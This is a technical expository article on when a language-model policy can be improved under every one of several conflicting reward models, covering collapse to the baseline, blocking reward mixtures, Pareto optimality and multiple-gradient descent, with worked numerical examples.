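# When no policy improves under every candidate reward: infeasibility and the return to the baseline policy

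## The requirement to improve under every candidate reward, and two ways it fails

Developers of language-model assistants usually retrain them with a reward model, a second neural network that scores how good an answer to a question is. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits the reward model to those comparisons, and a training algorithm then changes the assistant so that its answers score higher. This process depends on the reward model being right. If a developer has several reward models and their scores conflict, it is unclear which one to train the assistant on. One cautious rule is to accept a change only if it doesn't lower the assistant's score under any of them. The rule protects users from a bad reward model, but it can also rule out every change worth making, leaving the assistant as it was.

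Conflicts of this kind are common. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used three public reward models to rank ten answers to each of 300 prompts, all written by the language model Qwen3. Two of the reward models, UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen, put 40.3% of answer pairs in opposite orders (random rankings would differ on half) and had the same top answer for only 19.7% of prompts. UltraRM-13B and the third model, Skywork-Llama, differed on 31.0% of pairs and had the same top answer for 35.7% of prompts.

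In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to the question of which is the greatest ever. Kendall's tau between two models' rankings averaged 0.55, which means that two models put a little over a fifth of the pairs of answers in opposite orders on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

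Different training data could explain much of this, but not all. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and still got widely varying scores for one factual answer about who created Superman. They attribute the variation partly to small preference datasets and partly to randomness in training. Some of that spread may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers, and so wouldn't affect the ranking results above.

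### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. For an assistant, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The expected return of a policy is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. An assistant that answers one prompt and stops collects a single reward, so its expected return is its average reward.

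There is a second way to write expected return, and most of the theory relies on it. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid \pi),$$

and the expected return under a reward $r$ is then each reward times its frequency, added up:

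$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose return under any reward is the average of the first two policies' returns. In the one-prompt case, the third policy is an assistant that tosses a coin to choose between two ways of answering.

The baseline policy, $\pi_0$, is the existing policy that a developer compares new ones against. Many papers call it the reference policy or the behaviour policy. For the assistant, it is the current version. In medicine, it is usually the current standard of care (*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, 2018), and no algorithm should leave patients worse off than they would be under that standard.

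A toy example from Banerjee and his co-authors shows why the comparison is worth making. It has three answers, a noisy estimate of how good each one is, and a baseline that picks among them at random. A policy that treated the estimates as exact had a 39% chance of doing worse than the baseline. A policy that moved less towards answers with uncertain estimates had a 0.15% chance. The noise in this example is unusually easy to handle because the algorithm has the exact uncertainty of each estimate.

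### Where candidate rewards come from

A candidate reward is a reward function that might be the right one, and the candidate set $\mathcal{R}$ contains all of them. The set can be a short list or a continuous region.

The short list is typically an ensemble, a handful of separately trained reward models. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give the usual rationale that models trained on the same finite data can fit it about equally well and still differ on unfamiliar inputs, where the data does not determine their outputs. They also warn that all members of an ensemble may share the same mistake. A change that every member scores as an improvement is therefore guaranteed to be one only if the true reward is one of the members or, because return is linear in the reward, a weighted average of them.

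Regions of candidate rewards arise when a developer keeps every reward consistent with what people did or said. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats each piece of feedback as a constraint. If a person prefers one course of events to another, the remaining rewards are those that give the preferred one at least as high a return.

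Similarly, if an expert's demonstrations are optimal, every reward under which they are optimal is an equally plausible candidate. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls these rewards the feasible set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra demonstrations by imperfect performers shrank this set.

A developer can also start from one reward, treated as a proxy for the real goal, and include every reward within some distance of it. Karwowski et al. measure distance by an angle between reward functions, which is zero exactly when the two rank all policies the same way. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise builds an uncertainty set around a given reward and looks for the lowest return a policy could have under any reward in that set.

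### Gain, and three strengths of the requirement

The gain of a policy under a candidate reward $r$ is its expected return minus the baseline's, with the same $r$ in both terms:

$$g_r(\pi)=J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_0).$$

The unanimity requirement allows a new policy only if $g_r(\pi)\ge 0$ for every $r$ in $\mathcal{R}$. The guaranteed gain is the best worst case on offer,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ g_r(\pi).$$

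If the policy in the first formula is the baseline itself, the two terms cancel, so its gain is exactly zero under every candidate reward, however much the candidates conflict. The guaranteed gain is a maximum over policies, so it cannot be negative if the baseline is one of the available policies. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) make this argument for uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, and the same argument applies to uncertainty about rewards. The subtraction also removes any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, and with it the harmless part of the spread among the Superman scores.

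*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) applied the requirement to learning how to treat sepsis from the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients, with the clinicians' own decisions as the baseline. One reward was for survival, and the other penalised treatment decisions that appeared fewer than ten times in the training records. These rewards represent two goals that both matter rather than two guesses at a single goal, but the requirement is mathematically the same in either case.

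The clinicians had an estimated survival return of 64.78 and a penalty of 13.58. A policy that maximised survival alone had a return of 97.68 and a penalty of 27.64. It was better than the clinicians by 32.90 on survival but worse by 14.06 on the penalty, so it fails the requirement to improve under every candidate reward.

One of the study's own methods, which was also set to maximise survival but had to meet the requirement, reached 66.11 and 13.42. The gains of 1.33 and 0.16 are about the size of the variation between random splits of the data. All these figures are estimates from past records, and no patient received the treatments.

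The requirement can be stated at three strengths. To see how they differ, suppose there is one prompt, two reward models, and an assistant that always gives answer A.

| Answer | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Gains over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 5 | 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 7 | 5 | +2, 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | +1, +1 |
| D | 9 | 2 | +4, −3 |

The weakest version is the unanimity requirement itself, under which a policy must do no worse under every candidate. A, B and C pass. A stricter version also requires the policy to do better under at least one candidate, which leaves B and C. The strictest version requires it to do better under every candidate by some margin $m>0$. Only C passes, and only if $m$ is at most 1. D fails every version, although its average score of 5.5 is higher than A's.

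The guaranteed gain in this case is 1, which answer C provides. Without C, the guaranteed gain falls to zero, but B is still better than A under one model and no worse under the other. So a guaranteed gain of zero rules out improvement by a margin under every candidate, but not improvement in the middle sense.

### Infeasibility, collapse and failed search

If we also remove B, only A and D remain. An assistant that gives D with probability $p$ and A otherwise has gains of $4p$ and $-3p$, and the second is negative unless $p$ is zero. Only the baseline passes the weakest version of the requirement. No policy passes the two stricter versions, because a gain of zero is not an improvement.

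In the second situation, infeasibility, no policy satisfies the constraints, not even the baseline. This cannot happen under the weakest version of the requirement if the baseline is available and the developer can compute returns exactly. It can happen when the requirement demands a strict margin, as here, and some candidate sets make any margin unattainable. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every "at least as high" comparison, so it stays in the candidate set unless someone removes it, and every policy has a gain of zero under it. Thresholds set from outside have a similar effect. Satija and colleagues note that if a user demands a return that the data cannot guarantee, their algorithm can report that it found no solution.

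Infeasibility also arises when the class of permitted policies leaves out the baseline. Suppose the current assistant picks at random between two answers. One scores 4 under the first reward model and 0 under the second, and the other scores 0 and 4, so the assistant averages 2 under both models. If the developer insists that the new assistant always give the same answer, either choice gains 2 under one model and loses 2 under the other, so neither meets even the weakest version of the requirement. A developer who replaces a large model with a smaller one could have the same problem, since the smaller model may be unable to reproduce the old behaviour.

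Then there is estimation error. One of the tests in the hospital paper accepts a policy only if, for each reward $k$,

$$\hat J_k(\pi)-c_k\ \ge\ \mu_k,$$

where $\hat J_k(\pi)$ is the policy's estimated return, $c_k$ is a safety allowance for limited data, and $\mu_k$ is the baseline's observed return. Put the baseline in the place of $\pi$. Its estimated return is roughly $\mu_k$, so after the deduction it falls short by about $c_k$ and fails its own test. The allowance normally shrinks towards zero as the data grow, but with few records it can be large. A related trouble, which Petrik and colleagues describe, occurs when a test sets the new policy's worst case against the baseline's best case.

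The other failure is collapse to the baseline, where some policies satisfy the constraints but none improves on the baseline. In the example with A and D, only the baseline satisfies them. If there were also an answer A′ with the same scores as A, an assistant could switch to it without violating the constraints. Its behaviour would change, but it would score no better under any candidate reward. Satija and colleagues describe their main optimisation problem as "always realizable" because the baseline satisfies its constraints, which rules out infeasibility but not collapse.

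Collapse occurs most simply when a developer records demonstrations from the baseline policy, assumes that this policy is optimal, and keeps every reward consistent with that assumption. It is then optimal under every candidate reward, so no policy can improve on it under any of them. Collapse can also occur when each candidate on its own leaves room for improvement. The exact condition concerns weighted averages of the candidates.

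An optimiser can also return the baseline, or something close to it, because its search failed to find a better policy that would pass. Such a result is not evidence about the constraints. The risk is slight for a small problem with known dynamics and a finite list of candidates, because linearity makes the search for the guaranteed gain a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly. But Petrik and colleagues prove that with uncertain dynamics the corresponding problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Training a large neural network is not guaranteed to find the best policy either.

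The hospital results seem to include a case of this. When the method with the safety allowance was set to maximise survival alone, it returned a policy with a survival return of 65.95 and a penalty of 13.37. The paper elsewhere gives 65.95 as the clinicians' own survival return on a test set, so the method had probably returned the clinicians' policy. When survival and the penalty were given equal weight, the same method found a policy with a survival return of 86.37 and a penalty of 2.58. This policy is better on both counts, even though the first search was supposed to maximise survival alone. Satija and colleagues tuned the settings of their methods, so the two searches may not have run under identical conditions, and they say this optimisation problem is difficult enough to need heuristics. Still, someone who saw only the first run could easily have concluded that the two rewards left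 no room for improvement.

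## The exact condition for collapse

A blocking mixture is a weighted average of the candidate rewards, with non-negative weights that add up to one, under which the baseline is already optimal. Finding one proves that no policy has a positive gain under every candidate, whereas a failed search for such a policy proves little. If a policy did have a positive gain under every candidate, the weighted average of those gains would also be positive, and the policy would beat the baseline under the mixture, which is impossible because the baseline is optimal there. Conversely, under mild assumptions, a blocking mixture exists whenever the guaranteed gain is zero.

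### From single candidates to weighted averages

Suppose there are finitely many candidates, $r_1,\dots,r_n$. In terms of occupancy measures, the gain of a policy under a reward $r$ is

$$g_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d^{\pi}(s,a)-d^{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)\,r(s,a).$$

For a fixed policy, the gain is linear in the reward. So if weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ combine the candidate rewards into a mixture $r_w=\sum_i w_i r_i$, the policy's gain under the mixture is the weighted average of its gains under the candidates.

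An average is never below the smallest number that goes into it, and it equals that number if all the weight is there. A policy's worst gain over the candidates is therefore also its worst gain over all their mixtures:

$$\min_{i}\ g_{r_i}(\pi)=\min_{w}\ g_{r_w}(\pi).$$

The next step requires a convex set, one that contains every average of its members. Adding every mixture to the set of candidate rewards makes it convex without changing which policies pass or how large the guaranteed gain is.

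The guaranteed gain is the outcome of a game. One player picks a policy, and an opponent who has seen it picks the weights that make its gain smallest. If the opponent had to pick the weights first, the policy player could choose the best policy for that particular mixture, so the outcome would be at least as good for the policy player. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is in fact the same, provided that both players choose from sets that are convex and compact (closed and bounded) and that the gain is linear in each player's choice. Hence

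$$\max_{\pi}\min_{w}\ g_{r_w}(\pi)\;=\;\min_{w}\Bigl[\max_{\pi}J_{r_w}(\pi)-J_{r_w}(\pi_0)\Bigr].$$

The expression in brackets is the baseline's shortfall under a mixture, the amount by which the best policy for that mixture outperforms the baseline. The shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the baseline is optimal for the mixture. So the guaranteed gain is zero exactly when a blocking mixture exists. Otherwise, it equals the baseline's smallest shortfall across all mixtures.

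A close precedent comes from apprenticeship learning, where the goal is to do at least as well as an observed expert without knowing the reward. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted average of known features of the state, with unknown weights. Each feature serves as a candidate reward, and the expert is the baseline. They swap the maximum and minimum in the same way, show that the game's value is never negative, and note that it can be positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

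### What the derivation assumes

The assumptions about policies hold if there are finitely many states and actions and the developer allows randomised policies. Karwowski and colleagues state that the possible occupancy measures are then all the weighted averages of a finite set of points, one for each deterministic policy (a policy that always takes the same action in the same state). Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that such a set is convex and compact. The baseline must also be one of the available policies, because otherwise the shortfall could be negative.

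A finite list of candidates needs no further condition, because the possible weights already form a convex and compact set. A continuous region of candidates needs to be closed and bounded. Suppose the candidates are $cR$ for one reward $R$ and every $c$ above 0 and up to 1. They all rank policies identically, so a policy that is better than the baseline under one is better under all. But its gain shrinks towards zero along with $c$, so the guaranteed gain is zero even though the gain is positive under every candidate. No mixture of these candidates blocks the improvement. The reward that is zero everywhere would block it, but that reward is only a limit of the candidates and not in the set.

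### A worked example

Suppose an assistant always answers a certain prompt with a medium-length answer, M. It could also give a long answer, L, or a short one, S. Four reward models disagree about length, and these are the gains over M:

| Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | +4 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| S | −1 | +2 | +1 | +0.5 |

With only R1 and R2 as candidates, neither answer alone improves under both, because L loses under R2 and S loses under R1. But if the assistant gives L with probability $p$ and S otherwise, its gain is $4p-(1-p)=5p-1$ under R1 and $-p+2(1-p)=2-3p$ under R2. Both gains equal 7/8 at $p=3/8$.

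By the minimax formula, no policy can guarantee a gain of more than 7/8. Under the mixture $\tfrac38 R1+\tfrac58 R2$, L gains $(3\times4-5)/8=7/8$ and S gains $(-3+10)/8=7/8$. No policy can gain more than 7/8 under this mixture, so none can gain more than that under both R1 and R2.

Now add R3. The same policy has a gain of $-3\times\tfrac38+\tfrac58=-\tfrac12$ under R3, so the developer has to use L less. At $p=2/9$ the gains under R1 and R3 are both 1/9, and the gain under R2 is 4/3. Adding R3 has therefore reduced the guaranteed gain from 7/8 to 1/9.

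R4 removes what is left. For a policy that gives L with probability $p_L$ and S with probability $p_S$, R1 requires $p_S\le 4p_L$ and R4 requires $p_S\ge 8p_L$. Both conditions hold only if $p_L$ and $p_S$ are zero.

| Candidates | Best policy | Guaranteed gain | Mixture that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | L 3/8, S 5/8 | 7/8 | 3/8 R1 + 5/8 R2 |
| R1, R2, R3 | L 2/9, S 7/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 R1 + 5/9 R3 |
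| R1, R2, R3, R4 | M | 0 | 0.4 R1 + 0.6 R4 |

Under the last mixture, L has a gain of $1.6-2.4=-0.8$ and S a gain of $-0.4+0.3=-0.1$, so M is the best answer. But L scores highest under R1 and S scores highest under the other three, so M is not the best answer under any single candidate. A developer who checked the reward models one at a time would find an improvement on M under each, and could easily miss that no change is an improvement under all of them.

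The weights also show which candidates conflict. R2 and R3 have no weight in the blocking mixture, so dropping either or both would not help. Dropping R4 restores the guaranteed gain of 1/9. Dropping R1 instead raises the gain to 0.5, because S then improves on the baseline under every remaining candidate.

For larger problems, Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds both the policy and the weights by playing the game repeatedly. It starts with equal weights, finds the best policy for that mixture, and then moves weight towards the features on which this policy did worst relative to the expert. After many rounds, it returns a policy that picks one of the policies it found, at random, and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

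With R1 and R2, this procedure would first choose L, which gains 1.5 under the equal mixture, compared with 0.5 for S. Because L loses under R2, the procedure would then shift weight to R2. Once R1's weight fell below 3/8, S would become the better answer and weight would start to move back to R1. Over many rounds, the share of L would approach 3/8.

### Why the policy must be free to randomise

If the assistant had to give the same answer every time, the exact condition would fail. With R1 and R2 as the candidates, its only options would be L and S, each with a worst gain of −1, and M, with a worst gain of zero. It would have to keep the baseline even though no blocking mixture exists. A blocking mixture therefore always proves collapse, but its absence guarantees an improvement only if the policy may randomise. Petrik and colleagues give a similar example for uncertain dynamics.

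Training on the worst-case mixture doesn't solve this problem either. Under $\tfrac38 R1+\tfrac58 R2$, L and S are equally good, and so is every way of randomising between them. A training algorithm that maximised this mixture could therefore end up always giving L, which loses under R2. Zahavy and colleagues prove more generally that for some objectives, including ones that reward variety in behaviour, no fixed reward has optimal policies that are exactly the ones the developer wants. Like Syed and Schapire, they instead average a sequence of policies trained on changing rewards.

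Instead of tossing a coin at the start to choose which of several policies to follow, one can use a single policy that chooses actions at random within each state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, show that such a policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any such coin toss. They study long-run average costs rather than discounted rewards, but Karwowski and colleagues give the corresponding way to recover a policy from a discounted occupancy measure.

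The amount of randomness can also be small. In Luo and Pappas's setting, a policy with the best attainable trade-off between $K$ objectives needs to combine at most $K$ deterministic policies. The example with R1, R2 and R3 needs only two.

A neural network of fixed size is a harder case because it may be unable to represent the average of two policies that it can represent separately. The developer can restore the missing averages by keeping both trained networks and choosing between them at random. Averaging the networks' parameters is not equivalent, because the resulting network need not behave like either original or like a random choice between them.

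### No worse everywhere, better somewhere

Even when the guaranteed gain is zero, a policy can be better than the baseline under some candidate reward and worse under none. If no such policy exists, the baseline is called Pareto-optimal, or efficient, in the literature on multiple objectives. For a finite list of candidates, the baseline is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for some mixture that gives every candidate a positive weight.

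One direction is easy to check. If a policy did better than the baseline under one candidate and no worse under the others, it would also do better under any mixture with all-positive weights, so the baseline could not be optimal for that mixture. The argument fails if some weights are zero, because the policy may improve only under a candidate with zero weight.

The earlier example with answers A, B and D has this gap. B's gains over the baseline A were +2 and 0, and D's were +4 and −3. A mixture with all weight on the second reward model blocks improvement by a margin, since B then ties with A and D scores below A. But if the first model has any weight, B beats A, so no mixture with all-positive weights makes A optimal.

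The converse, that a Pareto-optimal baseline always has such a mixture, relies on linearity. If the set of achievable returns had a curved edge, there could be points where the ratio of the gain under one candidate to the loss under another grew without limit as the loss shrank. No pair of positive weights could make such a point optimal. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* (Isermann, 1974) shows that this cannot happen in linear problems, where every Pareto-optimal solution also meets a stricter standard called proper efficiency.

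Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that for finitely many states and actions, the vectors of discounted returns form a closed convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The set of achievable returns therefore has flat sides. Its corners come from deterministic policies, and the returns of Pareto-optimal policies all lie on its boundary. For linear problems in general, *A Parametric Simplex Algorithm for Linear Vector Optimization Problems* (2015) states that non-negative weights that are not all zero correspond to the impossibility of improving every objective at once, and strictly positive weights correspond to Pareto optimality.

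In the example with four reward models, M is also stuck in this sense. Under the mixture 0.4 R1 + 0.6 R4, M is ahead of both alternatives by enough that R2 and R3 can be given a little weight. With weights of 0.38, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.58 for R1 to R4, L has a gain of −0.88 and S a gain of −0.03. All the weights are positive and M is still the best answer, so no policy can improve under one of the four without losing under another.

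### Baselines that already use every action

The assistant in the example never gives L or S. Most language models are much harder to block when used as the baseline, because they assign some probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones.

When the baseline gives every answer some probability, a mixture of the candidate rewards can rule out improvement on the baseline only if it gives every answer the same score. Otherwise, moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one would raise the baseline's return under the mixture, so the baseline would not be optimal for it. In problems with many states, the equivalent condition is that every policy has the same return under the mixture. This condition applies whenever the baseline gives every action a positive probability in every state that any policy could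 reach.

Mifrani (2024) reaches a matching result in *Multiple objective linear programming over the probability simplex* for several linear objectives and a single probability distribution, which is the one-prompt case. If a baseline policy gives every option a positive probability and is Pareto optimal, then every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

With two candidates, the non-constant parts have to cancel exactly. Unless one candidate is constant, the two are therefore exactly opposed, and each ranks all policies in the reverse order of the other. R1 and R4 are nearly opposed. The exact opposite of R1 would have gains of −4 for L and +1 for S, whereas R4 has gains of −4 and +0.5. This small difference matters a great deal for one kind of baseline but has no effect for the other.

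Take R1 and R4 as the only candidates. If the baseline always gives M, it is stuck, because the mixture 0.4 R1 + 0.6 R4 blocks it. Now suppose the baseline gives L with probability 0.2, S with probability 0.4 and M with probability 0.4. A new policy cuts L to 0.125 and S to zero and gives M the rest of the time:

| Change | Effect under R1 | Effect under R4 |
|---|---|---|
| L down by 0.075 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
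| S down by 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Total gain | +0.1 | +0.1 |

This policy is better under both candidates. When the baseline always gives M, no policy is better under both, because a change can only add L and S, and adding enough of either to raise the reward under one candidate lowers it too much under the other.

The improvement may be very small if the baseline rarely uses the actions in question. In this example, the guaranteed gain is a quarter of the baseline's probability of giving S, provided the baseline gives L at least 3/16 as often as S. If the baseline gives S only 0.4% of the time, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.001. This is not strictly collapse, but a developer would struggle to measure such a small gain. A language model that gives every answer some probability but almost always gives the same one is, in practice, close to the deterministic case.

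Three or more candidate rewards can cancel out even when no two are opposed, and this becomes more likely as candidates are added. With all four reward models, weights of 5/11, 1/11, 1/11 and 4/11 for R1 to R4 give L a gain of $(20-1-3-16)/11=0$ and S a gain of $(-5+2+1+2)/11=0$. M's gain is zero by definition, so the weighted mixture scores all three answers equally. Every policy is then Pareto-optimal, and using L and S no longer improves on M under every reward model.

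Mifrani gives a linear programme that detects this situation by searching for positive weights that give every option the same total score. If it finds any, every policy is efficient and the developer can stop looking for an improvement, whatever the baseline is. The weights 5, 1, 1 and 4 would pass this test.

### Opposed and constant rewards

If the candidate set contains two exactly opposed rewards, every baseline collapses, whatever the other candidates are. A gain under one is a loss under the other, so a policy can pass only if its gain is zero under both.

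This happens in Abbeel and Ng's earlier approach to apprenticeship learning, which Syed and Schapire set out to improve. It allows the unknown feature weights to be positive or negative, so the opposite of every possible reward is also possible. Nothing can then be guaranteed beyond matching the expert's total for each feature, which is what the algorithm aims to do. Syed and Schapire point out that the resulting policy does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly".

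They avoid the collapse by assuming that the developer knows whether each feature is good or bad, which rules out the opposite rewards. Their method can also represent a feature whose sign is unknown by listing it together with its negative, but each pair then cancels and the guaranteed gain goes back to zero. So the improvement comes from what the developer knows about the features, and a more thorough search can't replace that knowledge.

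A constant reward also makes the guaranteed gain zero, as the all-zero reward did earlier, but no policy does worse than the baseline under it. If we include a constant reward as a third candidate alongside R1 and R2, the policy that gives L with probability 3/8 and S with probability 5/8 still gains 7/8 under both R1 and R2. Its gain under the constant reward is zero, so it passes the unanimity requirement and improves on the baseline under two of the three candidates.

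The test with all-positive weights handles the constant reward correctly, because L or S still scores higher than M under any mixture that gives R1 and R2 some weight. A developer who finds a guaranteed gain of zero should therefore check whether a constant candidate alone causes it before concluding that the rewards conflict. The same applies to a reward that varies from state to state but gives every policy the same return.

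### The local version for gradient training

Developers usually train neural networks in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, which gives the direction in the space of the network's parameters that raises a return fastest. With several candidates there are several gradients, $h_1,\dots,h_n$, and a small step $v$ changes the return under candidate $i$ by about $h_i\cdot v$. The best worst-case improvement from a step of length at most one follows from the same swap of maximum and minimum:

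$$\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\ \min_i\ h_i\cdot v\;=\;\min_{w}\ \Bigl\|\sum_i w_i h_i\Bigr\|.$$

If some weighted average of the gradients is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so no direction raises every return at a positive rate and the policy is Pareto-stationary. *Multiobjective Programming and Weighting Scalar Problem* (2025) states the same condition for smooth problems in general and notes that it holds wherever no alternative improves all objectives at once. So the network's current policy is Pareto-stationary if a blocking mixture exists for it.

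Désidéri (2012) turned this into a training method in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*. According to *A two-stage search algorithm for constrained multi-gradient descent* (2025), the method uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as the common direction. For example, if two gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −1), the shortest average is (1, 0), with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. A small step in that direction raises both returns at the same rate, although the gradients have opposite signs for the second parameter.

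This works because the shortest vector $u$ satisfies $h_i\cdot u\ge\|u\|^2$ for every gradient. If some gradient violated the inequality, shifting a little weight towards it would make the average shorter. The method therefore improves every return until the shortest vector has length zero. Désidéri proves that the method converges to a Pareto-stationary point. *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* extends the convergence analysis to a broader class of loss functions and describes the direction as maximising the smallest improvement. The direction is therefore the local counterpart of the guaranteed gain.

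A Pareto-stationary policy may be far from the best one available. Return is linear in the occupancy measure but not in a network's parameters, so gradients can cancel at a point where a larger change to the parameters would improve every return.

Gradients can also vanish because the baseline almost never gives some answers. In the usual softmax parameterisation, each answer has an adjustable score, and the gradient with respect to that score is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. If a baseline gives L and S with probability 0.001 each, the largest entry in its gradient under R1 is about 0.004. The gradients under R1 and R2 are then both close to zero, even though a large change to the policy would guarantee a gain of almost 7/8. Training may stall near the baseline, and the developer could mistake this for collapse. Checking for a blocking mixture would distinguish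 the two, because none exists for R1 and R2.

The difference between improving every return and improving only some matters here too. If one candidate's gradient is zero, putting all the weight on it gives an average of length zero, so the multiple-gradient method stops even if another return could rise without lowering the rest. A single constant candidate reward would stop it before the first step. Ta (2024) found that this kind of early stopping is common when several agents learn together, each with its own reward. Ta's modified method, MGDA++, provably reaches Pareto-optimal solutions, not just points where the objectives can't all be improved at once. The proof covers only smooth, convex problems with two objectives.

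## What exactly must be better than the baseline

Even when no blocking mixture exists, a developer can end up with the baseline because of how the test compares a new policy with the baseline. The unanimity requirement evaluates both policies under the same candidate reward, lets gains in some situations offset losses in others, and uses only average returns. A test that differs in any of these ways can reject policies that the unanimity requirement would allow, sometimes leaving only the baseline.

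### The same reward on both sides

In the earlier example, answer A scored 5 under both reward models and answer C scored 6 under both. Suppose the developer adds 10 to all of the second model's scores. C's gain over A is still 1 under each model, but A's scores are now 5 and 15, and C's are 6 and 16. A cautious developer who compares C's lowest score (6) with A's highest (15) will reject C.

That developer is applying the test

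$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}J_r(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}J_r(\pi_0).$$

The minimum on the left and the maximum on the right can come from different candidate rewards. The test then evaluates the two policies under different rewards, at most one of which is right. The baseline itself passes this test only if its return is the same under every candidate.

Petrik and colleagues show how badly such a test can go wrong. They assume that the reward is known but that the transition probabilities, the chances that each action leads to each next state, are uncertain. A hypothesis here is one possible set of these probabilities. In their example, the effects of every action are known in one state and very uncertain in another. The baseline takes the best action in the uncertain state but a slightly worse one in the other.

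| Hypothesis | Optimal policy | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +11 | +10 | +1 |
| Unfavourable | −9 | −10 | +1 |

The optimal policy's return is 1 higher than the baseline's under both hypotheses, but the test rejects it because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, +10. The uncertain state affects both policies' returns equally, so it has no bearing on which policy is better. Petrik and colleagues point out that the loss from using this test can be arbitrarily large. Yet the worst-case bound they prove on how far a policy can fall short of the optimum is the same for both forms of comparison, so a developer who looked only at the bound would have no reason to prefer either.

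The example also works for uncertain rewards. If the transitions are fixed and two candidate rewards value the second state differently, the numbers in the table can stay the same, with "candidate reward" replacing "hypothesis". Petrik and colleagues say that extending their method to uncertain rewards is straightforward, but they don't work it out.

A milder test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's actual return. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) considers this test because a company often has enough records to know how well its current policy performs. The paper notes that the test can still reject a policy that is better under every hypothesis. In the example above, the optimal policy would pass if the baseline's actual return were −10 and fail if it were +10. Even this test can't be used when the reward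 is uncertain, because records show what the baseline did but not which candidate reward should be used to value it.

Comparing the new policy's worst return with the baseline's worst return leads to the opposite error. Suppose the baseline's return is 2 under one reward model and 10 under another, and a new policy's returns are 3 and 4. The worst return rises from 2 to 3, but the return under the second model falls by 6. This test accepts every policy that meets the unanimity requirement, because the smallest return can't fall if none of the returns do, but it also accepts many policies that don't meet it.

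Comparing both policies under the same reward only helps if the candidate set preserves how their scores are related. Suppose A scores between 4 and 6 and C always scores 1 more, so C is better under every candidate. If the developer records only the two ranges, 4 to 6 for A and 5 to 7 for C, and allows every combination, one candidate will give A a score of 6 and C a score of 5. C's worst gain is then −1, the same as in the worst-against-best test. A developer who keeps only the highest and lowest score that an ensemble gives each answer therefore loses the information needed to show that C is better.

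### Why uncertain transitions are harder than uncertain rewards

In Petrik and colleagues' example of why a policy may need to randomise, the baseline returns 2 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. One alternative returns 3 and 1, and a second returns 2 and 2, so their gains over the baseline are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Tossing a coin between them gives a gain of 1/2 under both hypotheses. The coin toss would still fail the worst-against-best test, because its worst return is 1.5 and the baseline's best is 2.

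Every deterministic policy in this example has a guaranteed value of 0, so no fixed multiple of that value can match the randomised policy's 1/2. The same is true when rewards are uncertain, as in the earlier example with long and short answers.

Petrik and colleagues prove that even checking one fixed policy is NP-hard. Finding the policy's smallest gain means finding transition probabilities that lower its return while raising the baseline's. The same probabilities affect both policies, and their effects compound from step to step. The proof turns a logical formula into a decision problem of this kind, in which each assignment of true or false to the formula's variables corresponds to a choice of transitions. The gain reaches a particular low value only if some assignment makes the formula true, and no efficient method is known for deciding that in general.

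This obstacle disappears if only the reward is uncertain. One can then compute the gain under each candidate reward or, if the candidates form a region bounded by a manageable number of linear inequalities, solve a linear programme. The obstacle returns if the transitions are uncertain too, because that problem includes the hard case where only the transitions are uncertain.

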